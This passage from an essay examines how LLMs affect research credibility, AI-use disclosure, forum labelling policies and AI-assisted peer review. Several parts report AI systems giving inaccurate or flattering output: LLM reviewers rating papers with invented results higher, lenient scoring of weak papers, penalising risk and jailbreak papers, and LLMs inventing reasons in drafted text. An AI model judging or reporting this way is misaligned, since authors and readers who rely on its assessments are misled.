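Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors and reviewers will also rely more on authors' track records and institutions. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, cites a controlled experiment in which an author's prominence swayed reviewers' assessments. Anonymous review limits this at conferences, but preprints, forum posts and company reports usually have names on them.

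To see who would lose, suppose in the invented example that 60% of papers from a well-known lab are sound, compared with only 20% of papers from unknown authors, and that the rates of polish are the same as before.

| Paper | Chance it is sound, before LLMs | After LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, well-known lab | 86% | 61% |
| Polished, unknown author | 50% | 21% |
| Unpolished, unknown author | 6% | 14% |

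Both polished papers lose credibility, but the unknown author who could already write well loses the most. Her paper's credibility falls by more than half. A reader who only has time for papers with at least an even chance of being sound would once have read it but will now skip it. An unknown author with good results and poor English benefits, because readers would once have given her paper a 6% chance of being sound, and now that an LLM can polish it, they give it 21%, the same as other polished papers by unknown authors.

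The evidence on whether AI helps actual newcomers is mixed. Filimonovic and colleagues found that output rose by 82% among early-career LLM users and 64% among senior ones. They also found a rise of 97% among users in countries whose languages are furthest from English, compared with 57% in English-speaking countries. But at *Organization Science*, AI use didn't reduce the disadvantage that teams from non-English-speaking countries faced at the first screening.

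How much a name matters also depends on what venues do with papers they can't review. In Fourie's model, expert reviewers read a quarter of submissions. The venue either rejects the rest unread or gives them to an automated screen, which passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. For the two groups above, if the venue rejects everything unread, a paper without its approval has a 53% chance of being good if it comes from the well-known lab and 16% if it comes from an unknown author. With the screen, those chances fall to 25% and 5%. Readers learn little from a rejection when nobody read the paper, so they rely on the name instead. The model isn't based on data, and the result reverses if both groups usually do good work. But it suggests that an overloaded venue can increase the value of a famous affiliation even if its reviewing is perfectly anonymous.

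It is unknown whether newcomers to safety research already get less of a hearing. They seem vulnerable to this because much of the field's work appears on forums, under the author's name and without assigned reviewers. Readers who know that Pangram flagged 74% of sampled posts by new LessWrong users have a reason to skip unfamiliar names, and those who do will also ignore newcomers who wrote every word themselves.

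### Code, data and replication

Newcomers can do better by giving readers something to check. Public code used to be partly a signal of effort, like prose, but an agent can now produce a tidy repository in an afternoon. Still, if a reader runs a researcher's sabotage monitor and it catches 41 of 50 attempts, it doesn't matter who wrote the code or how long it took. The researcher can also publish all 50 transcripts, which a stranger can read without knowing anything about her.

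Checking research takes readers time. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that expert attention, reliable replication and the inspection of data and code are becoming the scarce resources in publishing. Kostakos proposes saving reviewers' time by having them ignore most of the writing. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief, which people would read to judge whether the work is worthwhile, and an appendix of any length, which AI systems would use to rerun the code and recompute the statistics.

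Fourie warns that authors can run these automated checks themselves and fix only the problems the checks detect. A study can also pass every check and still be unimportant. According to *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), studies by autonomous research agents score well on rigour but below human work on novelty and significance.

None of this helps much with conceptual alignment work, which has no code to rerun. Kostakos would put the whole essay in the appendix and have people judge a brief on what it argues and why that matters. That leaves it unclear who would check the argument. To find out whether it holds, a reader has to work through it step by step or ask the author to defend it.

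## Who vouches for a claim that an AI worded?

A reader who can't check an argument herself can ask its author to defend it. That only works if the author believes what the text states, and an author who let an LLM do the wording may not. Readers could allow for this if authors disclosed how much an LLM had helped them. Very few do, and experiments suggest this may be because disclosure makes readers trust them less.

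### What it costs to admit AI use

In all 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants trusted people who disclosed using AI less than those who didn't. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), which gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

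Glessmer (2025) notes that the students trusted the professor who used AI less than one who had used a human teaching assistant, so they weren't just objecting to his getting help. In the experiments, participants also trusted a person who used AI less than an AI system that did the same job alone.

Trust fell even when people explained that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector.

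Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust because people still expect others to do their work themselves. They tested this in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). Ninety-four people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. One group saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading icon. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, and a 95% confidence interval for the 0.43-point gap runs from about 0.04 to 0.82. The first group also thought that his way of working was less typical and that he was less committed to his job and less authentic. A replication found the same pattern.

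A dismissal letter is probably close to the worst case for disclosing AI use, because most people would want a manager to write one himself. Few readers feel that way about a Methods section. The penalty may also fall more on the author than on the work. In a study by Rae that Akpinar and colleagues review, an AI label didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but they thought its creator was less qualified and less hard-working. If the same holds for research, disclosure should do less harm in anonymous peer review than on a forum, where safety researchers post under their own names.

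*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Those who learned at the start that AI had written the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of it, but they still trusted the institution behind it. When people found out only afterwards, they lost trust in the institution. Readers of professional-quality messages didn't suspect AI unless someone told them, so an institution that didn't disclose its use of AI had little reason to fear early discovery.

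*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared short and detailed notes about AI use in news articles. Only the detailed notes reduced trust, but both kinds made readers more likely to check the article's sources, and the detailed notes had the larger effect. This is good news for anyone who wants safety claims scrutinised, because a reader who trusts a paper a little less and opens its transcripts is doing what a reviewer should do.

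### Why so few authors disclose

Researchers at Peking University found that about 70% of journals have rules on AI use, yet only about 0.1% of papers disclose any. Some authors who disclosed nothing may not have used an LLM, or may have used one only for copy-editing that their journal exempts. But estimates of LLM use are in the tens of percent of papers, so many authors must have used one without disclosing it.

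Schilke and Reimann's results make that silence easy to understand. Suppose that disclosure lowers a reader's trust in an author by 16%, as it did for the professor, and that exposure lowers it by twice as much. The second figure is invented, since the experiments are cited here only for the finding that exposure lowers trust more than disclosure does. If the chance of exposure is p, silence lowers trust by 32% × p on average, which is less than 16% whenever p is below one half. At a journal that never runs a detector, p might be 5%, and the average loss from silence would then be 1.6%, a tenth of the loss from disclosure.

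Low disclosure may also prolong the trust penalty. If trust falls because AI use seems unusual, it should recover as people get used to it. But when one paper in a thousand discloses using an LLM, the few authors who disclose it still look like exceptions, however many of their colleagues use one.

Authors who follow the rule are therefore usually worse off than those who ignore it. Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations that require disclosure should also enforce it and present AI use as a normal part of the job. Without enforcement, readers don't benefit much either, because they can infer almost nothing from a missing note.

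### The argument that LLM text isn't testimony

Trust experiments can measure how readers react to AI-worded text, but they can't settle whether the reaction is justified. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that it is. The essay appeared on LessWrong and later shaped the site's rules. Its author starts by rejecting a natural thought, which is that if two people publish identical texts, it can't matter how each of them arrived at it. The argument against this goes roughly as follows:

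1. Readers can't check most of what they read, so they have to rely on each other.
2. They therefore treat a statement as an assertion. They assume that the writer believes it, has good reasons for believing it, and will answer questions about it.
3. Readers keep writers honest by remembering who turned out to be right, by cross-examining them, and by tracing claims back to whoever first made them.
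4. Nobody stands behind LLM text in this way. The LLM has no reputation to lose and won't go on thinking about the question, and the person who posted the text may never have held the belief.
5. So people shouldn't share LLM text as though someone had written it.

Tracing claims matters because two reports may have one origin. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness, not two. Similarly, two posts on safety research might both mention that some monitoring method fails on newer models, and readers might take this as independent confirmation when each author had let an LLM fill in the background.

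TsviBT also challenges anyone who thinks their own case is an exception. TsviBT argues that if the LLM's text contains something surprising, either you haven't investigated it and don't know enough to post it, or you have and could write something better yourself. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

The middle part of that challenge is weak. Someone who has spent a month on an experiment may understand it perfectly and still write poor English, and readers rate LLM-edited abstracts as slightly clearer than the originals. TsviBT would rather have the clumsy version, because a reader can often work out what a struggling writer meant. That may be true for a patient reader with one post to read, but a reviewer with a dozen papers may give up.

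Commenters also disputed step 4, arguing that LLMs do investigate. One pointed to GPT-5 writing code and correcting itself during a science task. TsviBT answered that the essay meant the kind of investigation that creates new concepts. It is harder to maintain that nothing in an LLM resembles inquiry now that agents run experiments and write up the results, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. TsviBT adds that even if LLMs have minds, their text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it, just as a colleague's opinion doesn't become yours when you paste it under your name.

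### Does it matter who wrote a true sentence?

The simplest reply is that readers should judge the text and ignore where it came from. A commenter on *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026) argued this after another user compared AI labels to the list of ingredients on a food packet. The commenter said we need the list because we can't see what is in the food, whereas everything in a piece of writing is on the page.

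Some writing is worth the same whether or not an LLM produced it. One commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. By assumption, anyone can easily verify that the number works. The second contains first-person accounts of human rights abuses, collected from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. The number would be worth just as much if an LLM had produced it, but the veterans' stories would be worthless.

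Safety research contains both kinds of statement, often in the same paragraph. If the researcher with the sabotage monitor publishes her 50 transcripts, readers can count the 41 catches. They can't see whether she tried three other prompts first or left out a run that went badly. When she writes "we fixed the prompt before testing", readers have to trust her, so it matters that the words are her own. In a conceptual argument, readers can check each step, but "I looked for a counterexample and couldn't find one" is testimony. A company's risk report may be mostly testimony, since the evidence stays inside the company.

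Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about LLMs, has a personal rule that fits this distinction. He writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I" himself. He will let an LLM draft documentation for his code, but he deletes sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the LLM has made up the reason. An LLM that drafts a paper from notes could likewise write "we chose this threshold to limit false alarms" when the researcher had kept the default.

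Human ghostwriters raise a similar problem. Dawn Drescher, in a comment on Tremlett and Francis's *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), says that busy senior researchers fairly often talk an idea through with junior colleagues, who then write the article. She sees no reason to treat an AI ghostwriter differently. Nick Laing, another user, thinks human ghostwriting is wrong too, because readers have a right to know whom they are dealing with.

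A junior colleague who drafts an article for a senior one usually understands the topic, can ask what the senior colleague meant, and will face criticism if the article is wrong. An LLM can ask questions too, but few people require it to, and it bears none of the consequences. A commenter on TsviBT's essay observed that LLMs are also so cheap that people can use them for text nobody would have paid a ghostwriter to produce.

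Ghostwriting shows that a person can vouch for words she didn't choose. Lawyers often draft witness statements, which still count as evidence once the witness has read and signed them, because the other side can question her about every line. On this view, an author makes LLM text her own testimony by checking each claim and accepting responsibility for it. TsviBT partly agrees, conceding that the objection weakens as an author changes more of the text, and predicts that an author who checked properly would change a lot.

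Most real cases fall somewhere between the copied answer and the fully checked statement. The commenter who came up with the Collatz example had doubts about a post that the LessWrong user Buck had written with Claude's help. Two passages, about Buck's teenage years and the opinions of people he knew, would have been false testimony if Claude had invented them. Buck then published his original draft, which contained both passages word for word. The commenter accepted that they were honest, but found it hard to decide whether Claude had "generated" the post. Readers could confirm that Claude hadn't invented the passages only because the draft still existed.

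### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong already required users to vouch for AI-assisted text when TsviBT's essay appeared. Its policy from early 2025 let established users post such text if they had added significant value, on the condition that "you must vouch for everything in the result". They could not include anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. AI agents could take part only with a human who vouched for the result. The one exception was for an agent with little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

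Moderators can't see whether somebody spent 40 minutes on a post, but they can often recognise the style of AI assistants, which the policy also prohibited. In practice this amounted to a ban on LLM writing. The moderators later admitted enforcing it mostly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

In 2026 LessWrong replaced the policy with one based on labels. LLM output must now go into a separate block that names the model. This includes text that an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially revised. It excludes light editing, code, and posts in the author's own words that draw on facts or arguments an LLM helped to find. The policy defines "substantially" only as "We'll know it when we see it." A detector automatically rejects posts with too much unlabelled LLM text.

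The announcement quotes the synopsis of TsviBT's essay, including the claim that LLM text has no human-like thinking behind it, but adds that people can accept the rule without being confident of that claim. For the moderators, it is enough that the author didn't produce the words. They describe an author who, when a reader asks why he is so confident about some claim, rereads the sentence and realises that he isn't. One moderator, however, worries less about false "I" statements than about the promise implied by any post that its author thought each sentence worth the reader's time.

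Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his own widely read posts, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He often dictates a complete rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He thought readers would assume a labelled block was low-effort and skip it. He would have preferred a tag for the whole post with several levels of LLM involvement.

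The moderators wouldn't accept the tag. Readers of a post marked as half AI-written can't tell whether the author was surprised by a result or an LLM added the surprise. But the moderators told Nanda that his posts were fine. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, explained that he hadn't considered transcription when he thought about the policy. An LLM may tidy a transcript, suggest a new order for the sections or change a few scattered sentences, but it may not rewrite several sentences in a row or add paragraphs. All four posts Nanda listed had also scored 0.0 on the site's detector.

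That answer makes sense for the posts but is awkward for the policy. Nanda had described the LLM's assistance as substantial, yet the detector found no sign of it. Authors who read the rule strictly will label such posts, while those who have noticed how the moderators apply it won't. Critics on the site complained that this rewards less scrupulous authors.

Nanda also suggested that authors could declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Many new users make this declaration above text that is mostly poor LLM output, and some respected users had got it wrong too. The moderators offered a compromise in which authors can show them a heavily edited post before publication and ask for permission to leave out the blocks.

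One user in the discussion dictated two-thirds of a long series and had Claude clean up the transcripts. He said he hadn't noticed Claude adding or dropping any points. When he later reread the cleaned-up text, he found it "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. He mostly blamed his dictation, which had skipped steps that only he could fill in. So Claude may not have distorted anything, but he had still been ready to vouch for text that hardly anyone else could have followed.

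### Research that an AI did alone

Another dispute concerned alignment research that AI systems do almost entirely by themselves. Before the 2026 rule took effect, one user argued that labels would discourage authors from doing such research. Someone who spent weeks guiding an agent to a good result would then have to persuade people to read it even though it carried the same label as careless LLM text. The user thought producing the research should be enough.

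A moderator answered that the site, which restricted AI-written text, had no objection to AI doing the research, and guessed that LLMs had done much of the work behind a recent empirical post by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The moderator also doubted that current LLMs could produce alignment research on their own cheaply enough to matter. If they did, an expert could verify the result, then either write it up or use their own reputation to get it read. The moderator thought it over 80% likely that such work would come first from AI companies. Anthropic's publication of fixes that its agents proposed for alignment failures fits that guess.

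The user proposed instead that people with a good record on the site could post LLM-written research under a better label, and would lose the privilege if the research repeatedly turned out to be bad. Under both this plan and the moderator's, a person puts their reputation behind the work, as TsviBT wants, but only the moderator's plan requires that person to write the text. Writing it takes an expert perhaps a day, and makes it more likely that she has understood the result. Under the user's plan, capable newcomers could get the better label only after building up a record some other way.

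### The EA Forum's rules

The EA Forum tried disclosure first. On 7 May 2026, Tremlett and Francis announced that authors who used an LLM to write substantial parts of a post had to say so at the top. They rejected a ban because some writers find LLMs very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also didn't want to rely on votes alone, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, which readers discover only after spending time on them.

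Commenters soon raised drawbacks of disclosure. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher and forum user, pointed out that a notice at the top of a post looks like a warning, so authors might work in ways that avoided it, even if their posts got worse. Tremlett confirmed that the plan was partly to slightly discourage using AI for the final draft, but expected that posts would rarely suffer. Another user, Austin, complained that the notice was scaring people into disclosing mere copy-editing, which made readers start with a pointless sentence.

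After eight weeks, on 3 July, the forum replaced the rule with automatic Pangram labels because some authors had been disclosing too much and others too little. The moderators had already been using Pangram privately to decide who should have disclosed, and found it remarkably accurate. They label posts by score band because they don't want to depend on exact scores. Authors can dispute a label. The forum doesn't label comments, but it still asks people to disclose AI use in them.

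| How the post came about | LessWrong, 2026 | EA Forum, May 2026 | EA Forum, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM corrected the grammar | No label | No disclosure | Probably no label |
| An LLM redrafted the author's text | Labelled block | Note at the top | Label if the score is high enough |
| An LLM wrote it from the author's notes | Labelled block | Note at the top | Label if the score is high enough |
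| An LLM found the facts and the author wrote the text | No label | No disclosure | Probably no label |

Automatic labels remove the incentive to hide an LLM's help when Pangram can detect it, and honest authors no longer look worse than dishonest ones. Readers also know that the forum scans every post, so a label doesn't imply that the author tried to conceal something. But authors can see the label while the post is still a draft. Some will rewrite the text themselves, as the moderators would like, while others may try different models until the label disappears.

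The labels also don't show whether the author checked anything. Brad West, a user who defends writing with AI, pointed out that someone could accept an LLM's mistaken research and describe it in his own words; neither forum would label that post.

LessWrong's moderators featured a post on solar storms whose author had used LLMs in the research. A reader later showed it to an expert and reported that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post then tentatively accepted that it contained more errors than it should have, but still thought that its main thesis held and that the complaints about LLM-assisted research were misplaced.

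## Do AI-assisted reviews judge papers differently?

An AI-assisted review is a peer review that an LLM wrote or substantially reworded. After authors complained about their ICLR 2026 reviews, the AI-detection company Pangram scanned all the conference's reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews (21%) were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. The scan covered 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers, according to daily.dev's summary of Nature's news report, *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*.

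Pangram's model sorted each review into one of five grades, from fully human-written, through light, medium and heavy AI editing, to fully AI-generated. The company also ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, to measure false alarms. The model labeled about 1 in 1,000 of these reviews as lightly edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated, so false alarms can't explain the 21%. But the test doesn't show how well the model distinguishes heavy editing from full generation, so some of the 15,899 reviews may have started as a reviewer's own rough notes.

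AI text was much rarer in the papers than in the reviews. Pangram classed 1% of the papers as fully AI-generated and 9% as more than half AI text, though ICLR had already removed some of the worst cases. Perhaps people take more care over a paper that will carry their name than over an unpaid, anonymous review.

Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, put ICLR 2027 at 60,000 submissions and shared a post stating that this exceeds all previous years combined. At last year's rate of nearly four reviews per paper, ICLR would need more than 230,000 reviews. The number that will be AI-generated isn't yet known.

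Some of the 2026 reviews were bad. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who complained about too much empty space in a paper, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures. Another reviewer pasted in an LLM's answer, including its opening remarks to the user. But people also wrote careless reviews before LLMs, so a few bad examples can't show whether AI-assisted reviews judge papers differently overall.

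### Scores in real reviews

Emi found that the more AI text a review contained, the higher its score tended to be. He concludes that reviewers are leaving the judgement to AI as well as the wording, because otherwise AI-written and human-written reviews would have the same average score. That doesn't quite follow because, as at the interpretability workshop, reviewers who use LLMs may be more generous anyway, or may have had better papers to review.

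Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, tried to separate these explanations. They counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if Liang and colleagues' mixture model attributed more than 15% of it to an LLM. These are the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Human-written review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
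| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers in general, and they seemed to give AI-assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. Adjusting for the papers' subject areas barely changed that figure.

The table compares different papers, so the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews may have been better than the ones that didn't. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared ratings of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received at least one review of each kind. Ratings from AI-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher for human-written papers and 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted ones. The extra boost for AI-assisted papers was thus 0.10 points, down from 0.38, and could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

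Leniency towards weak papers could explain what remains. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. Where that reviewer had given a 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews rated the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. For good papers there was hardly any difference. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers in this comparison were in the weakest group, against 28% of the human-written ones. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to weak papers and treat all others normally, AI-assisted papers will appear to get an extra

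0.45 × (0.52 − 0.28) ≈ 0.11 points,

even if no reviewer or LLM cares how a paper was written. That is almost exactly the 0.10 that remained.

So leniency towards weak papers accounts for the gap between reviews of the same paper, and most of the original 0.38 came from comparing different papers. A small preference for AI-worded papers is still possible, because each quality group had too few AI-assisted papers (29 to 173) to detect it, and a single review is a noisy measure of quality.

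Like the paired comparison at the workshop, this one controls only for the paper, so the 0.24-point difference could still reflect which reviewers use an LLM.

Leniency matters most if it gets weak papers accepted. Sharma and colleagues checked how often a review's rating matched the conference's decision, counting any rating above 5 as a vote to accept. Human-written reviews matched the decision 78% of the time and AI-assisted ones 74%. For papers that the set-aside reviewer had rated 5, 92% of the mismatches among AI-assisted reviews were votes to accept a paper that ICLR rejected. Area chairs or other reviewers evidently outweighed many of these votes.

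Area chairs also use LLMs to write metareviews, which summarise the reviews and justify a decision. At ICLR 2025, 49% of metareviews appeared AI-assisted. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those with an AI-assisted metareview had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write metareviews for 230 papers, it accepted 19% of them, while the chairs had accepted 47%, so the chairs don't seem to have been copying an LLM's verdict. Chairs may find an LLM more useful for summarising the praise in an easy acceptance than for explaining a rejection.

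### What reviewers write about

A review's substance can also change without its score changing. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to label sentences in ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by subject, such as originality, soundness, clarity or a summary of the paper. It then compared 9,775 apparently AI-assisted ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025 with as many from ICLR 2023, which it treats as unaffected by ChatGPT.

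The AI-assisted reviews devoted more of their space to summarising the paper and less to its originality and clarity. Wu and colleagues compared 5,884 reviews of each kind from NeurIPS and found little difference in this balance. NeurIPS mostly publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so the shift may occur mainly in reviews of weaker papers, as the leniency seems to.

The comparison is flawed because the two sets of reviews come from different years. The number of ICLR papers in the data more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the conference must have taken on many new reviewers. These newcomers might have said less about originality even without an LLM, since judging it requires knowing the earlier work. The paper also describes replicability inconsistently, as getting both more and less attention in AI-assisted reviews.

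Among the AI-assisted reviews, how often a reviewer mentioned a subject was almost unrelated to the score, with no correlation stronger than 0.06. A drop in comments on originality may therefore affect authors and area chairs who read the reviews more than it affects the average rating. This could matter a good deal in safety research, where, for example, a reviewer who doesn't know that someone tried the same monitoring method two years ago can't warn the area chair.

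### LLMs as the only reviewers

Real AI-assisted reviews mix an LLM's opinion with a person's. To see what the LLM contributes, researchers have had models review papers alone.

Older models rated papers much more generously than human reviewers did. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 submissions, and nearly all its ratings were 6 or 7, regardless of what human reviewers had thought of the paper. On average, it rated human-written papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers had, and AI-assisted papers 2.2 points higher. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted almost everything, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds.

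In practice, reviewers who use LLMs are much less generous than this. They may lower the suggested score, ask the LLM to be critical, or use it only to write up an opinion they already hold.

Newer models are better at telling good papers from bad. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) tested three of them on 50 accepted and 50 rejected ICLR papers. GPT-5.5 predicted the decision correctly for 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 78% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

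They then simulated a conference using 100 human-written ICLR submissions and, for each, a competing paper that DeepSeek models wrote from its keywords. An LLM played the reviewers, the authors replying to them and the area chair, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6.

| Reviewer model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
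|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The experiments in the AI-written papers were never run because they would have cost too much. Instead, an LLM predicted the results, and Li, Gu and colleagues capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. All three models gave these papers higher average scores even though the results were invented. A person reading only the paper might not have noticed either, but the scores are a bad sign for a conference that hopes to use LLMs to filter out empty submissions.

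It is less clear that people would have ranked the papers differently. Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science judged 15 pairs without knowing which paper was which. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10, with 3 ties, which could easily be chance. These were also the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewer had favoured the AI paper most, so it was most likely to be wrong about them.

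Rewording alone also raised scores. When an LLM polished 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the results, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Comparing the same research in two wordings is close to the test that was missing at the interpretability workshop, except that the reviewers here were LLMs. The gain is small, but many papers score just below a conference's acceptance threshold.

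The most worrying result for AI safety is that AI models scored papers about risks and failures lower than papers proposing new methods. The risk papers included studies of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), audits for bias, and diagnoses of model errors. Li, Gu and colleagues matched each one with a methods paper that ICLR's human reviewers had given the same score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored the risk papers 0.48 points lower, and DeepSeek scored them 0.31 points lower.

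Revising these papers didn't reliably raise their scores. GPT-5.5's average score for one group fell from 5.00 to 4.75 after five rounds of revision based on its own comments. Li, Gu and colleagues call this pattern "inevitable rejection", which is too strong, because Gemini's average for the same group rose above 6 for two rounds before it fell back. They suspect that developers train LLMs to prefer positive responses, and that this preference carries over to their reviews of papers with bad news.

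Real AI-assisted reviews may not have the same bias, since a person can overrule the LLM. But much safety research reports bad news. If a busy reviewer pastes papers into an LLM, a paper about nine sabotage attempts that a monitor missed may get a worse review than an equally good paper that presents a slightly better monitor.

### Experiments with real reviewers

ICML, another big machine learning conference, ran the most direct test of whether LLM use changes decisions. In 2026 it randomly assigned some of its reviewers and main-track papers to a policy that either banned LLM use or allowed limited assistance. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

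Because ICML assigned the policies at random, the result can't be due to generous reviewers choosing to use LLMs. It is good evidence that permitting some LLM help doesn't inflate scores much, but weaker evidence about the effect of using an LLM, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using one. If, hypothetically, 70% of reviewers with permission used one, the two groups' rates of use would differ by only 47.5 percentage points, and the measured effect would be about half the real effect of using an LLM.

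The experiment also doesn't settle what happens when a reviewer lets an LLM write the whole review, because the permissive policy didn't allow that. Some reviewers surely did it anyway, since 36.5% of those under that policy admitted to at least one prohibited use, but they were probably too few to change the average much.

In 2025, ICLR had an LLM comment on reviews rather than papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and describe it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). It looked for vague criticism, questions the submitted paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent the reviewer suggestions. The reviewer could ignore them, and authors and area chairs never saw them.

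Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and used 22,364 as a control group. About a sixth of the selected reviews got no feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to fix. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% made real changes to their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. That figure is probably higher than it would be for all revised reviews, because all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions.

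Two of the published examples show how reviewers revised their comments. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of models from Meta. The system pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. This saved the authors from answering a question their paper had already answered. Another reviewer objected that a paper dealt only with image classification. The system offered two sample questions about extending the method to other tasks, and the reviewer pasted in both word for word. That review also became more specific, but the reviewer hadn't thought of the questions.

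The feedback also lengthened authors' replies by 6% and reviewers' answers to them by 5.5%. Average scores didn't change significantly. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of those with none. With a third of the papers in the control group, a 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the feedback may have had no effect on acceptance or a small positive one.

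### The AI reviews at AAAI 2026

AAAI went further and supplied an AI review of every main-track paper that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, explain that the conference labelled these reviews clearly and didn't replace human reviews with them. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation.

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

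Afterwards AAAI surveyed authors and committee members, who could rate individual reviews. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews did better than the human ones on six of nine questions. Their biggest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three, as respondents rated them more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and give unhelpful suggestions.

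| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | Committee members | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught | Committee members | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation of the paper | Committee members | 13.8% | 55.6% |
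| It raised important points that the human reviews had left out | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance badly. This fits the drop in comments on originality at ICLR, though neither result is conclusive alone. People also found the reviews too long.

Enthusiasts and people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer the survey. Only 575 of the responses about AI reviews came from authors, though the conference had more than 75,000, and authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. Just 12 came from area chairs, so the survey can't establish what the people who recommend decisions thought. Because every paper got an AI review, there was also no control group to show whether the reviews changed which papers AAAI accepted. The 13.8% suggests that the reviews changed some people's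 minds, but it doesn't show whether those people's judgments became more accurate.

### Better comments, fewer opinions

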